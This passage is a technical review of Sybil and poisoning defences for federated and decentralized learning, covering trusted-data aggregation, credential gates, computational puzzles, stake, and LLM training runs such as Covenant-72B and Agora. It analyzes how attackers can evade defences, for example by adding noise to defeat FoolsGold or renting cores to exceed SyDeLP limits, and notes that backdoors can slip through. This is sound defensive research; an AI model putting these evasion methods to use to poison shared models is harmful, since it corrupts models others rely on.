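Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, introduced the best-known defence based on trusted data. The server collects a small clean dataset, 100 examples by default, and trains on it to obtain its own update $g_0$. It gives each client update $g_i$ a trust score $s_i$, the cosine of the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative. Then it scales all updates to the length of $g_0$ and averages them by score:

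$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i} \sum_i s_i\, \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i, \qquad s_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$$

With 60% of clients malicious and colluding, FLTrust's model misclassified 4% of handwritten digits, the same as plain averaging without an attack. On a less evenly distributed version of the digits, a model trained only on the server's 100 clean examples had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

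The extra assumptions are an honest server and clean data that resemble the clients' data. The number of identities also still matters, because a client's share of the average depends on the other clients' scores, even though its own score does not. If 99 honest updates score 0.5 each and 10,000 Sybils score 0.1 each, the Sybils hold 95% of the weight. Every update with a positive score points at least slightly in the server's direction, so the Sybils cannot reverse the server's update. They have much more freedom in directions that the server's data do not measure, and a backdoor may lie in one of those.

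Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) make a stronger-sounding claim in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*. They say their method works with any number of malicious clients, provided that the server is honest and has trusted data, and at least one client is honest. The server measures each submitted model's loss on the trusted data, splits the models into low-loss and high-loss groups, and averages those in the low-loss group.

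Their argument for it is short. Let $L$ be the true loss and $L_S$ the loss on the server's data, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\delta$. If the server keeps only the model with the lowest $L_S$, that model does at least as well on the server's data as the average honest model. Switching between the two losses costs $\delta$ each time, so

$$L(x_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{N_t} \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} L(x_i) + 2\delta$$

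where $N_t$ is the number of honest clients and $x_i$ the model that client $i$ submits. The number of attackers does not appear, because the server measures each model separately. But this inequality covers a server that keeps one model, while the actual method averages a whole group, which could include many Sybils with a fairly low loss. Like most of the theorems, the bound also fails to rule out backdoors.

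The experiments tested mild conditions, in which five of ten clients were malicious, all clients had similar data, and the attackers did not coordinate. Under label flipping, the method kept 98.4% accuracy on handwritten digits, while accuracy fell to 41.3% with the median and 48.7% with Krum. The server had 4,000 to 5,000 trusted images, nearly as many as each client had.

Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) show in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* that much poorer data can suffice. For a task with handwritten letters and digits, they gave the server 900 images generated from a computer font. In each round, the server discards the half of the updates that look worst on these images, takes the geometric median of the rest (the point with the smallest total distance to them), then briefly trains the result on its own images. With 60% of clients malicious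 and very uneven data, accuracy was 77%, compared with 5% for the geometric median alone. Training on the server's images alone gave at most 22%. Filtering without the extra training gave 2.2%, the same as guessing among 45 classes.

No theorem covers this method, but its robustness still depends on the fraction of updates that are malicious. Even if the filter discards only malicious updates, the geometric median loses its honest majority when more than three quarters of the updates are malicious, because most of those that remain are still malicious. With 99 honest clients, 297 Sybils are enough to reach the three-quarters threshold. The experiments tested up to 70% malicious clients.

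*FedGuard* (2025), which proposes another defence against a malicious majority, describes trusted-data methods in general as much less effective when data are very uneven or the malicious share is high.

Decentralized learning has no server to hold the data. The nearest substitute is for each node to test its neighbours' models on its own data, which are known to be clean. In the example network these data are very uneven, so $\delta$ would be large for many nodes. A node's own model would also tend to score best, because the node has just trained it on the same data. If the node always kept its own model, it would learn nothing from the network.

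### FedLAD and the assumption of redundant attackers

*FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) needs no trusted data. The server writes each client's model as a row of numbers, stacks the rows into a matrix and uses Gaussian elimination to find a set of linearly independent models, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. It averages these and discards the rest as redundant and possibly malicious.

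The paper assumes that malicious models are linear combinations of other models, but an attacker can submit models that are not. The proof shows that discarding linearly dependent models leaves the span, the set of all linear combinations of the models, unchanged. It does not guarantee that the server will obtain the particular combination it needs, the average of the honest models.

If the five numbers used earlier, 10, 11, 12, 15 and 100, are one-parameter models, they are all scalar multiples of each other, so the server keeps one and discards four. The elimination step selects the entry with the largest absolute value, so the server keeps 100.

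With real models the opposite problem occurs, and the malicious ones stay in. The image classifier in the experiments has about eleven million parameters, and ten separately trained models of that size are almost never exactly dependent, so there is usually no redundant model to remove. An attacker can make sure that none is redundant by adding a little random noise to each Sybil's model. It is therefore unclear what produced the advantage that Xiong and colleagues measured over the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

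The experiments used ten nodes, of which 20% to 80% flipped labels. The abstract reports a low attack success rate over this whole range, but the results section shows the rate rising sharply on two of the three datasets once more than half the nodes were malicious, as it did for the other defences. On the third dataset it rose sharply above 70%. The paper attributes this higher threshold to the dataset's 100 classes, since flipping two labels among so many has little effect. Accuracy also dropped sharply at 70% and 80%. These results do not support a claim that the defence survives a Sybil majority, even against attackers that only flip labels.

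### Admission by credential

A different response is to stop identities from being free. Tertulino and colleagues do this for hospitals, which public authorities already license. Their gate works in seven steps:

1. A hospital shows its licence and accreditation to an issuer, such as a licensing board or a health ministry, which checks them.
2. The issuer signs a credential that ties the hospital's address on a blockchain to an issue time and an expiry date.
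3. Anyone may pass the credential to the registry, a program that runs on the blockchain. The registry authorizes the address if the issuer's signature is valid, the credential has not expired, and it is newer than the last credential or revocation for that address.
4. In every round, the hospital trains the current global model and sends the registry a commitment, which is a cryptographic hash of the new model.
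5. The registry records the commitment only if the sender has a valid authorization at that moment.
6. The hospital sends the model itself directly to the aggregator.
7. The aggregator hashes each model it receives and combines only those that match a recorded commitment from the same sender.

A Sybil without a credential fails at step 3 if it forges one, at step 5 if it sends a commitment without one, and at step 7 if it sends only a model. The training experiments used a simpler registry in which the issuer enters the authorized addresses.

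The gate's security depends on four assumptions: that the issuer is honest and nobody has stolen its signing key; that signatures and hashes are secure; that the blockchain keeps its records intact and eventually includes every valid transaction; and that the aggregator follows the protocol and combines exactly the models that the registry admitted.

Under these assumptions, Tertulino and colleagues prove that no update from an identity without a valid credential contributes to the global model. Without the issuer's key, an attacker cannot produce a signature that the registry accepts. The blockchain does not include transactions with a forged sender, so a Sybil cannot submit a commitment in a hospital's name. The attacker also cannot swap a model after the commitment, because no other model has the same hash. The aggregator, which is assumed to be honest, ignores any update that fails these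 checks.

This guarantee holds for any number or fraction of Sybils, whatever they send. However, the paper states that it "follows from access control" and does not concern learning. It gives no error bound and does not limit what a credentialed hospital can send.

It also does not prove that each institution has only one identity. The credential contains an address and two dates but nothing that identifies the institution, so the registry would accept two addresses for the same hospital if the issuer signed both. Only the issuer can prevent this. For each Sybil, an attacker must therefore deceive or corrupt the issuer instead of just generating a key.

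The number of falsely issued credentials the system can tolerate depends on how the aggregator combines the admitted models. If it takes the median, 99 honest participants keep their majority against up to 98 false credentials, whereas a single one may be enough to ruin the model if the aggregator takes a plain average.

### The hospital experiment

Tertulino and colleagues predicted patient deaths using records from MIMIC-IV, a research database. Their model used seven variables, including age and the number of diagnoses. They divided 546,028 admissions, 2.16% of which ended in death, unevenly among the ten simulated hospitals. In one of the random divisions, the hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions each, and their death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%.

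Training lasted 50 rounds, and 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils joined the ten hospitals in round 10, making up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of participants. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum were configured for the true number of Sybils, as far as each rule's limits allowed, which is an advantage that no real defender has.

The measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 0.874 and the median 0.893. Results varied between runs by about 0.03 for averaging, so small differences mean little.

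**Identical Sybils** sent the same random model. Plain averaging fell to 0.826 with two Sybils and to 0.568 with five. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum kept their normal accuracy with up to 33% Sybils but failed at 50% and 60%. With ten Sybils, the median produced a model that gave every patient the same risk.

Norm clipping, which shrinks unusually large updates to the median size, tolerated a slightly larger share of Sybils. It scored 0.880 at 50% Sybils and 0.435 at 60%. The score at 50% was high only because the implementation uses the smaller of the two middle sizes as the median when the number of participants is even, and with ten Sybils the smaller one came from a hospital. FoolsGold, which gives little weight to participants whose updates resemble each other, scored 0.888 at every share.

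**Noisy Sybils** each added their own random noise to the shared random model. Five were enough to defeat FoolsGold, because the noise made them less alike than the hospitals. The AUC fell to 0.464, and by round 26 the Sybils had all the weight.

The same noise helped the other rules. With ten Sybils and strong noise, the median and the trimmed mean each scored 0.79 and Krum scored 0.897, because noisy Sybils no longer formed a tight cluster. With weaker noise, Krum and FoolsGold both scored about 0.89, and the median stayed at 0.5. No single amount of noise defeated every rule, so the attacker has to know which rule is in use.

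**Label-flipping Sybils** trained on 5,000 real records each, with deaths and survivals swapped. The authors assume here that the attacker has such records.

| Defence | AUC with 33% Sybils | AUC with 50% Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
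| Gate, then plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

Krum's score of 0.113 is a practical example of the mirror image. Its model ranks patients mostly in reverse order, and reversing its output would give 0.887, about as good as an honest model. The ten hospitals and ten Sybils had trained equally good models on opposite labels, and Krum chose a Sybil's. FoolsGold withstood the attack because Sybils that learn the same flipped task send similar updates, but noise can disguise that similarity.

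The gate kept its attack-free accuracy against all three kinds of Sybil, even with 15 Sybils. It scored slightly below median aggregation, which the paper attributes to the gate's use of plain averaging, which drifted over many rounds. When the gate was combined with median aggregation instead, the AUC was 0.893 with 5, 10 and 15 identical Sybils.

These results are a test of the software more than of the idea, because the gate cannot let a Sybil in under the four assumptions. The registry rejected all 15,785 commitments that Sybils sent during training. In separate tests, it also rejected forged, expired, revoked and replayed credentials. No test covered a fake hospital deceiving an issuer, which is the most likely way for Sybils to get in.

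### Hospitals that poison their own updates

In the last experiment, the attackers were the one or two largest hospitals, not Sybils. They flipped the labels in their own data from round 10 on. The gate admitted them because they had valid credentials.

When the credential check was combined with plain averaging, one poisoning hospital lowered the mean AUC to 0.746. Two of the three runs ended close to normal, at 0.886 and 0.874, but the third ended at 0.480. With two poisoning hospitals, the runs ended at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. When the median replaced plain averaging, the AUC was 0.894 with one poisoning hospital and 0.893 with two, about the same as without poisoning.

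Plain averaging did so badly partly because it weights each hospital by the number of records it declares, and the attackers were the largest hospitals. A credential limits how many identities an attacker has but not how many records each identity declares, so a small hospital could exaggerate its size and gain the same influence. The experiments did not include this case. The median ignores declared sizes, so exaggerating them would not affect it.

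Tertulino and colleagues recommend the gate followed by a robust rule as the default. The gate fixes the number of participants, which makes a condition such as $f < n/2$ meaningful again, with $f$ now counting credentialed attackers. With ten hospitals, the median can tolerate four attackers. However, they tested only one or two attackers, and only untargeted attacks. They did not test backdoors or colluding insiders with a more carefully designed attack.

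### From one aggregator to gossip

All the training in this study went through a single aggregator, so the results apply only partly to gossip-based training. Tertulino and colleagues say that gossip-based training could use the same registry, but they did not test this.

Admission by credential also excludes Sybils in a gossip network. Each honest node can check its neighbours' credentials and commitments itself, so nobody has to trust a central aggregator. A malicious node may still combine models from Sybils without credentials, but it already counts as Byzantine and could have sent the same result without them.

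The commitments could also help against equivocation. If each node has to publish exactly one hash per round, it cannot send different models to different neighbours without at least one of them noticing. The registry would need a rule to enforce this limit, because it currently lets an authorized sender submit several commitments in a round.

The percentages do not apply to a gossip network, because credentialed attackers who are a small share of the network can still outvote the honest inputs at one node. The gate does not limit the local weight $b(i)$, so the median's success behind the gate is weak evidence that it would work on a sparse graph. The AUC values do not apply either, since they measure a single global model.

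The cost grows with the number of nodes. At the assumed prices, a commitment costs about $2.80 on the main Ethereum blockchain, so one round with 99 nodes would cost about $278. The same round would cost about $1.40 on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. Confirmation took about 11 seconds on an Ethereum test network and about one second on Arbitrum's test network, compared with five seconds of local training per round.

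Ordinary digital certificates from the same issuer would exclude Sybils equally well with almost no overhead, as the paper acknowledges. The paper argues for a blockchain because it makes admissions public and does not rely on the aggregator's operator to enforce them. The second reason is weaker in a gossip network, which has no such operator, but a shared record of revocations and commitments would still be useful.

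Under either version, the network is no longer permissionless. Licensing boards could issue credentials to hospitals, but a network of anonymous phone users has no obvious issuer.

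## Computing power as a limit on the number of Sybils

A network with no issuer of identities can instead require computing resources for each identity. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analyzes the limits of this approach in four lemmas. Its assumptions favor the defender: every message reaches everyone within a bounded time, and the attacker can neither break the cryptography nor flood the network. But a node knows strangers only by their messages, so it can either test their resources or trust what other strangers tell it.

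### Four lemmas about resource tests

A common test is a computational puzzle. The honest node sends a random value $y$, and the stranger must find $x$ and $z$ such that the hash of $x$, $y$ and $z$, written one after the other, ends in $n$ zero bits. The only known method is trial and error, which takes a number of attempts proportional to $2^n$, while checking the answer takes one hash.

The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to solve. An attacker with $\rho$ times that machine's resources can therefore present $\lfloor\rho\rfloor$ identities (Douceur's first lemma). If the slowest of the 99 honest nodes in the example network can just solve one puzzle in the time allowed, an attacker with 50 times its computing power gets 50 Sybils, enough to break any guarantee that requires attackers to be fewer than one third of all nodes.

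According to the second lemma, the number of Sybils has no limit if the honest node tests strangers one after another, because the attacker can solve a puzzle for one Sybil and then use the same machine for the next. All strangers therefore have to solve their puzzles at the same time. Storage is a partial exception. An honest node can make each stranger keep a large amount of random data and can ask for excerpts at any later time, so the attacker can never reuse that disk space for another Sybil. This also permanently ties up honest participants' disk space.

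The other two lemmas are about vouching, where a node accepts an identity if $q$ identities it has already accepted vouch for it. If $q = 10$, an attacker with the resources of 11 minimal machines can pass the test with ten identities, which can then vouch for any number of others.

Even an attacker with one minimal machine can get several identities accepted if the honest nodes run their tests at different times. It divides the 99 honest nodes into nine groups of 11 and presents a different identity to each group in turn. Each identity collects 11 vouchers, which is enough for every node in the network to accept all nine. A system that can tolerate one third of its identities being bad can then tolerate only one twenty-seventh of its participants being bad.

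Douceur concluded that resource tests require nearly equal machines and system-wide coordination of the tests, and that neither is realistic at large scale. Later designs mostly accept his first lemma and try to get around the second.

### A puzzle in every round

SyDeLP, the protocol by Mosqueda González and colleagues, makes every participant solve a new puzzle in every training round. Training nodes train the model on their private data. Verifier nodes maintain a blockchain, check the updates and combine them into one global model. A round has these steps:

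1. Each training node downloads the global model and looks up its own contribution score $\Phi$, which starts at 0.
2. It trains the model on its data and signs the result.
3. It evaluates a verifiable delay function. This is a calculation of a set number of steps, each of which needs the result of the step before, so extra processors cannot speed it up. The number of steps is $D f(\Phi)$, where $D$ is the initial difficulty and $f$ a discount for a good score. The calculation also yields a proof that others can check quickly.
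4. It sends the model and the proof to all verifiers within a time limit $\tau$.
5. The verifiers discard late updates, invalid proofs and second updates from the same key.
6. They apply a robust aggregation rule set for $\beta$ bad updates. With MultiKrum, they keep the $N - \beta$ updates with the lowest scores out of $N$ and average them.
7. They raise the contribution score of each node whose update they kept by one, and lower the score of every other node by one, though never below zero.
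8. They agree on a block that contains the updates, the scores and the new global model.

The input to the delay function includes the node's public key, its signature on the model and the hash of the latest block. The key prevents two Sybils from sharing one solution. The signature means a node has to finish its model before it can start the puzzle, and the hash prevents the attacker from solving puzzles in advance.

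The attacker can create any number of keys, but it can solve only $P$ puzzles of full difficulty per round. All participants must solve a puzzle again each round, within the same window, so the attacker cannot accumulate Sybils by reusing its hardware in the way Douceur's second lemma describes. Without the discount, the number of Sybils in a round could not exceed $P$, and the aggregation rule would be within its limit as long as $P \le \beta$.

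### How fast the difficulty may fall

The reduction in puzzle difficulty saves honest nodes some work, but a patient attacker can also earn it. In the first round, the attacker enters $P$ Sybils that send honest updates. In the second round, their puzzles are slightly easier, so the attacker has computing power left over for new Sybils, which also send honest updates. Once its Sybils exceed $\beta$, they all send poisoned updates at once.

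Mosqueda González and colleagues choose $f$ so that this attack produces at most $\alpha P$ Sybils in a training run of $T$ rounds, where the designers pick $\alpha \ge 1$. Suppose the attacker can add $sP$ Sybils in every round after the first. The total is then

$$P + (T-1)sP = \alpha P, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\alpha - 1}{T - 1}$$

In round $j$, the original $P$ Sybils have a score of $j-1$, and those that joined in round $i$ have a score of $j-i$. The work for all of them has to fit into the attacker's budget:

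$$P f(j-1) + \sum_{i=2}^{j} sP f(j-i) \le P$$

The discount is as generous as possible when the two sides are equal. Dividing by $P$ and writing $\Phi$ for $j-1$ gives

$$f(\Phi) = 1 - s\sum_{i=0}^{\Phi-1} f(i)$$

So $f(0) = 1$, $f(1) = 1-s$, and $f(2) = 1 - s - s(1-s) = (1-s)^2$. The pattern continues, and putting in the value of $s$ gives

$$f(\Phi) = (1-s)^\Phi = \left(\frac{T-\alpha}{T-1}\right)^\Phi$$

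Each round reduces the cost of the existing Sybils by a fraction $s$, which frees exactly enough computing power for $sP$ new ones.

Take a run of $T = 100$ rounds, an attacker with $P = 20$ and an aggregation rule set for $\beta = 40$. The largest safe value of $\alpha$ is 2, which makes $s = 1/99$ and $f(\Phi) = (98/99)^\Phi$. The attacker can add about one Sybil every five rounds:

| Round | Work for a node accepted in every round so far | Sybils |
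|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 |
| 25 | 78% | 24.8 |
| 50 | 61% | 29.9 |
| 75 | 47% | 34.9 |
| 100 | 37% | 40 |

The limit also holds for other schedules, such as resting some Sybils while others build up their scores. By the equation for $f(\Phi)$, for each Sybil active in the last round, its work in that round plus $s$ times its work in all earlier rounds is at least 1. The sum of this quantity over all such Sybils is at most $P + s(T-1)P = \alpha P$, so at most $\alpha P$ Sybils can be active in the last round.

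The discount weakens security. With no discount ($\alpha = 1$), the protocol could tolerate an attacker with $P = 40$, but with $\alpha = 2$ only half that. Choosing $\alpha = 3$ would reduce the final difficulty to 13% but lower the tolerable $P$ to 13. The designers must also fix $T$ in advance. If they extended the example run to 200 rounds with the same $f$, the attacker could reach 60 Sybils.

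### The spam experiment

Mosqueda González and colleagues tested SyDeLP by training a small neural network to separate spam from legitimate text messages. Training lasted 100 rounds and involved 100 nodes, 33 of them malicious. They compared SyDeLP with SybilWall and with MAB-RFL, a defence that adaptively selects which participants to include. The attackers flipped labels, reversed the sign of their updates or sent random values. The Sybils all sent the same model in one set of runs and each sent its own in the other.

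The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of spam the model catches with the share of its spam labels that are correct. SyDeLP stayed close to the no-attack score in more cases than the other defenses. MAB-RFL did so only against identical Sybils, and SybilWall did not counter the attacks effectively. However, Werthenbach and Pouwelse designed SybilWall only for targeted attacks, so it was not meant to stop attacks that use random values or reversed signs.

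No defence stopped diverse Sybils that flipped labels. The F1 score fell almost to zero, even though there were 33 attackers and MultiKrum was set to tolerate 40. The authors suspect that similarity measures cannot detect flipped labels when there are only two classes, or perhaps when the data is text. But Krum withstood label flipping by one third of participants in the hospital experiment, which also had two classes, so the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation. MultiKrum may also have made matters worse. It always discards 40 of the 100 updates, so if it keeps all 33 Sybil updates, they outnumber the 27 honest ones that remain.

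The experiment did not test the puzzles and the discount, which are the new part of the protocol, because it fixed the number of attackers at 33. The results therefore measure the performance of MultiKrum. Mosqueda González and colleagues left the blockchain and the patient attack for future work. In an extended version of the paper, they add a second dataset and a fourth kind of poisoning, and report that SyDeLP again did better than existing defences.

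### What the limit means in hardware

The guarantee depends on $P$, which nobody running the network can measure. A delay function prevents the attacker from using many processors to solve one puzzle faster, but not from solving many puzzles in parallel. If the slowest honest node can finish its puzzle on a single processor core, a server with 64 cores of the same speed can finish at least 64, while the example allows only 20.

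The attacker can also skip the training. Suppose a round lasts 60 minutes, and the slowest honest node needs 50 minutes to train and 10 to solve its puzzle. A Sybil that sends random values needs no training, so each of the attacker's cores can solve six puzzles per round, and four cores can support 24 Sybils, which exceeds the limit of 20.

Renting computing power makes this worse because the derivation assumes that $P$ is the same in every round. An attacker who rents enough cores to solve 41 puzzles in one round can enter 41 new Sybils, with no history of good behaviour, and exceed $\beta$ immediately. One round of poisoning may be enough to plant a backdoor or ruin the model, although later honest rounds could repair some of the damage.

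Raising $D$ means each Sybil needs more computing power, but it also excludes honest nodes with slow machines. Excluding them lowers $N$, and MultiKrum requires $\beta \le (N-4)/2$. With $\beta = 40$, there must be at least 84 participants, so if 40 are Sybils, at least 44 honest nodes must remain.

Nodes with unusual data are also at a disadvantage. MultiKrum set for 40 bad updates among 100 rejects 40 in every round, even when there is no attacker. If these rejections fell on honest nodes at random, an average node would gain about 20 points over 100 rounds and still have to do 82% of the initial work, compared with 37% in the table. Nodes whose data differ from the rest would be rejected most often and keep doing the full initial work. By comparison, a Sybil that sends a poisoned update after being accepted 99 times loses only one point, which increases the work for its next puzzle by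 about 1%.

Finally, SyDeLP relies on verifiers that receive every honest update and agree on one global model. An attacker that controlled the verifiers could bypass the filter, and SyDeLP has no separate puzzle for them, so the underlying blockchain must have its own protection against Sybils. A gossip network has no global model, and even a few Sybils can outvote the honest inputs at one node. Each node could require a separate puzzle from every neighbour, which would limit attack edges instead of identities, but an honest node with eight neighbours would then have to solve eight puzzles per round.

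### Entry fees, stake and reputation

Requiring each identity to solve a puzzle only once, at admission, takes less computing power. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* tests a gate that requires five seconds of computing per identity. One processor core can then create 300 Sybils in 25 minutes by solving the puzzles one after another.

The test measured how often the network's vote on whether to accept a new model matched the correct decision. With 300 Sybils making up 30% of the network, the vote was correct 62.8% of the time with the five-second gate. Weighting votes by a fixed initial stake gave 47.6%, slightly worse than chance. The paper's own method, which weights votes by past contributions, reached 84.2%. Its advantage depends on the Sybils having contributed nothing useful yet, and an attacker that behaves well at first could earn reputation just as it earns discounts in SyDeLP.

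Stake is money that a participant locks up and may lose for bad behaviour. Unlike processor time, a locked token cannot support two identities at once, so stake avoids the problem in Douceur's second lemma. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which both trainers and the validators that score their models must lock up tokens. The network averages the validators' scores, weighted by stake. A validator that divides its stake among ten identities therefore has the same total influence as before.

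This neutrality does not automatically extend to payments. FLock raises each validator's stake to an adjustable power when it divides the rewards. If that power were one half, a stake divided equally among four identities would count twice as much as the same stake held by one. If it were one, dividing the stake would gain nothing. In either case, the attacker is limited by its wealth, which honest participants find just as hard to observe as its computing power.

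### Covenant-72B and paid contributions

Permissionless training has already produced a large language model. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and anyone with suitable hardware could join over the internet. The model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

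The contributors supply computing power, not private data. They all train on public text, which makes it much easier to judge their work, because a validator can run its own tests on text of the same kind. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced the scoring system, Gauntlet, and first used it for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. In each round, the validator selects a few contributors and measures how much each one's update $\Delta_p$ reduces the model's loss $L$ on random text:

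$$L(\theta) - L(\theta - \epsilon\Delta_p)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model and $\epsilon$ is a small step size. These values vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the contributors it has just tested, and updates a long-term rating as in competitive games.

Gauntlet also checks whether contributors do their own work. The validator assigns each contributor its own portion of text and compares the update's effect on that portion with its effect on random text. Real training improves the model more on the assigned text. A contributor that copies someone else's update, or registers twice and sends the same update under both names, should show no such difference over time. The validator multiplies this result by the rating, so copies score close to zero.

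This may not stop an operator that trains once on the portions assigned to two of its identities and submits the result under both. The update would help with both portions, and because it is trained on more data, it might score better than separate updates for each portion. The simulations of Gauntlet covered a contributor with twice the usual data and one that had fallen behind the others, but not this case.

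Gauntlet's payment formula also discourages splitting. Each contributor's payment is proportional to the square of its margin over the lowest score. Lidin and colleagues give the example of a user with ten GPUs, who should earn more by combining them than by registering ten contributors. However, the ten contributors would earn more in total if each had a margin above about 32% of the combined contributor's, since $10 \times 0.32^2$ is slightly more than 1.

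The formula only affects an operator that wants money. A saboteur needs places in the average, where every selected contributor has an equal share. Covenant-72B had at most 20 places per round. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates and 16.9 were selected. Each contributor was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. To hold a majority in an average round, an operator would have needed nine places and therefore at least 72 of these GPUs, all doing work good enough for selection. That many GPUs would be expensive for a hobbyist but not for a company or a state.

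The validators scaled the updates relative to their median size, so no single contributor could dominate by sending a huge one. However, tests on ordinary text do not rule out a backdoor. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour may escape Gauntlet, and that a contributor can do damage once before its score falls.

The number of operators who took part in Covenant-72B is unknown. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities on the blockchain and call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can change owners. But one owner can hold several identities, so the true number could be below 70.

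The scores are only as trustworthy as whoever assigns them. *Bittensor*, the blockchain that Gauntlet runs on, originally let nodes rate each other, and *PoGO* (2025) describes the risk that colluding nodes inflate one another's ratings. Such ratings are a form of vouching and have the weakness Douceur described. Gauntlet instead relies on validators with a stake. In the 2025 version, a single validator, the one with the largest stake, chose the contributors and supplied the copy of the model that newcomers started from.

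### Agora and its gatekeeper

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Pluralis that lets people contribute consumer GPUs to train a model. The researchers used it to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days, with 330 contributor nodes. The model is too large for one consumer GPU, so they split it into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor holds a copy of one stage, receives intermediate results from the stage before and passes its own to the next.

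Although the run was described as permissionless, a central service called the Authorizer controlled who joined. It tested whether each node had enough memory and a fast enough connection, whether other nodes could reach it, and whether it ran an unmodified version of the software. Every node also needed an account. The Authorizer limited how quickly new nodes could join, assigned each one to a stage, and issued a short-lived credential that it could refuse to renew.

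One person could still run many nodes, and the Authorizer's database allows for several per account. But each node has to do real work on a real GPU, and its operator cannot choose which stage it runs. Pluralis also kept the most sensitive roles for itself, using its own machines to run the first and last stages and compute all the averages. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

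The averages have little protection. Agora weights each node's copy of a stage by the number of training examples the node has processed, and each node counts its own. A modified program could exaggerate this number or send a poisoned copy. Protection therefore depends largely on the check for unmodified software, which is difficult to enforce on a machine that the attacker owns.

Robust aggregation does not help with the intermediate results that pass between stages, because nodes use them directly instead of averaging them. In *Sentinel*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) place trusted verifiers between the stages to compare each result with a running average of earlier ones and flag large deviations. They successfully trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with as many as 176 workers, some of them malicious. Their method assumes that fewer than half the workers in each stage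 are malicious, which again requires a limit on Sybils. It bans a worker after five minor violations, but an attacker who can create identities freely could return under a new one.

### Sybils that collect the model

Dividing a model into stages creates a different use for Sybils. Pluralis wants contributors to share the income from a model, which requires that none of them can take a complete copy. A contributor that holds one stage has only a fragment, but it can leave and rejoin under a new identity in the hope of getting a different stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) calls this a piecewise Sybil attack.

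Suppose the model has $S$ stages with $R$ copies of each, and the attacker controls a fraction $p$ of all nodes. The attacker has a chance of about $pR$ of getting a particular stage at each time step, so its chance of having every stage after $T$ steps is roughly $(pRT)^S$ while $pRT$ is below 1. With $p = 0.1\%$ and $R = 10$, the attacker can expect to have most or all of the stages after 100 steps, or 50 minutes if each step takes 30 seconds.

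Long and colleagues make model fragments from different times incompatible. At regular intervals, two neighbouring stages agree on a random invertible matrix $M$. The first multiplies its output weights by $M$, the second multiplies its input weights by $M^{-1}$, and both then delete $M$. The two matrices cancel, so the whole model behaves as before, but they no longer cancel if an attacker combines an old copy of the first stage with a newer copy of the second. New participants have to wait two steps before they get a stage, so that nobody can rejoin in time to learn the matrix that connects two successive versions.

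In tests on a language model with one billion parameters, the combined fragments performed no better than an untrained model. Repairing them with further training took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch. The method added 1.6% to the running time of training. All the experiments simulated the network on a single machine.

The attacker can still succeed by getting all the stages at nearly the same time. Long and colleagues estimate the probability of this as $(T-2)(3pR)^S$ for models like current language models. With $S = 7$ stages, $R = 10$ and a new matrix every 30 seconds for 40 days, the probability is about 0.0003% if the attacker controls 0.1% of the nodes ($p = 0.001$). If the attacker controls 1%, the formula gives 25, which is too large to be a probability, and the attacker would almost certainly get the model.

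## Bounded degree and the number of attack edges

A network that cannot limit the number of identities might limit connections instead. The usual proposal is to cap each node's degree. Werthenbach and Pouwelse set this cap at 8 for both Sybils and honest nodes in the example network.

### What the cap does to the attacker's arithmetic

An attacker who wants an attack edge density of $\varphi$ needs $\lceil 99\varphi \rceil$ attack edges. Without a cap, a single Sybil could connect to all 99 honest nodes, so $\varphi = 1$ would take one Sybil and $\varphi = 4$ would take four. With a cap of 8, each Sybil can supply at most 8 of the edges:

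| $\varphi$ | Attack edges | Sybil neighbours per honest node | Fewest Sybils, no cap | Fewest Sybils, cap of 8 | Their share of all nodes with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11.6% |
| 1.5 | 149 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 19 | 16.1% |
| 2 | 198 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 20.2% |
| 4 | 396 | 4 | 4 | 50 | 33.6% |

The third column assumes that the attacker spreads its edges as evenly as possible.

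At $\varphi = 4$ the cap forces the attacker to generate 50 keys instead of four, which is no obstacle if generating keys takes no effort. The cap on honest nodes also limits the number of attack edges, but the limit is very high. The 99 honest nodes have room for 792 neighbours in total. They can stay connected to each other with 98 edges, which fill 196 of those places and leave 596 for Sybils, or about six per honest node.

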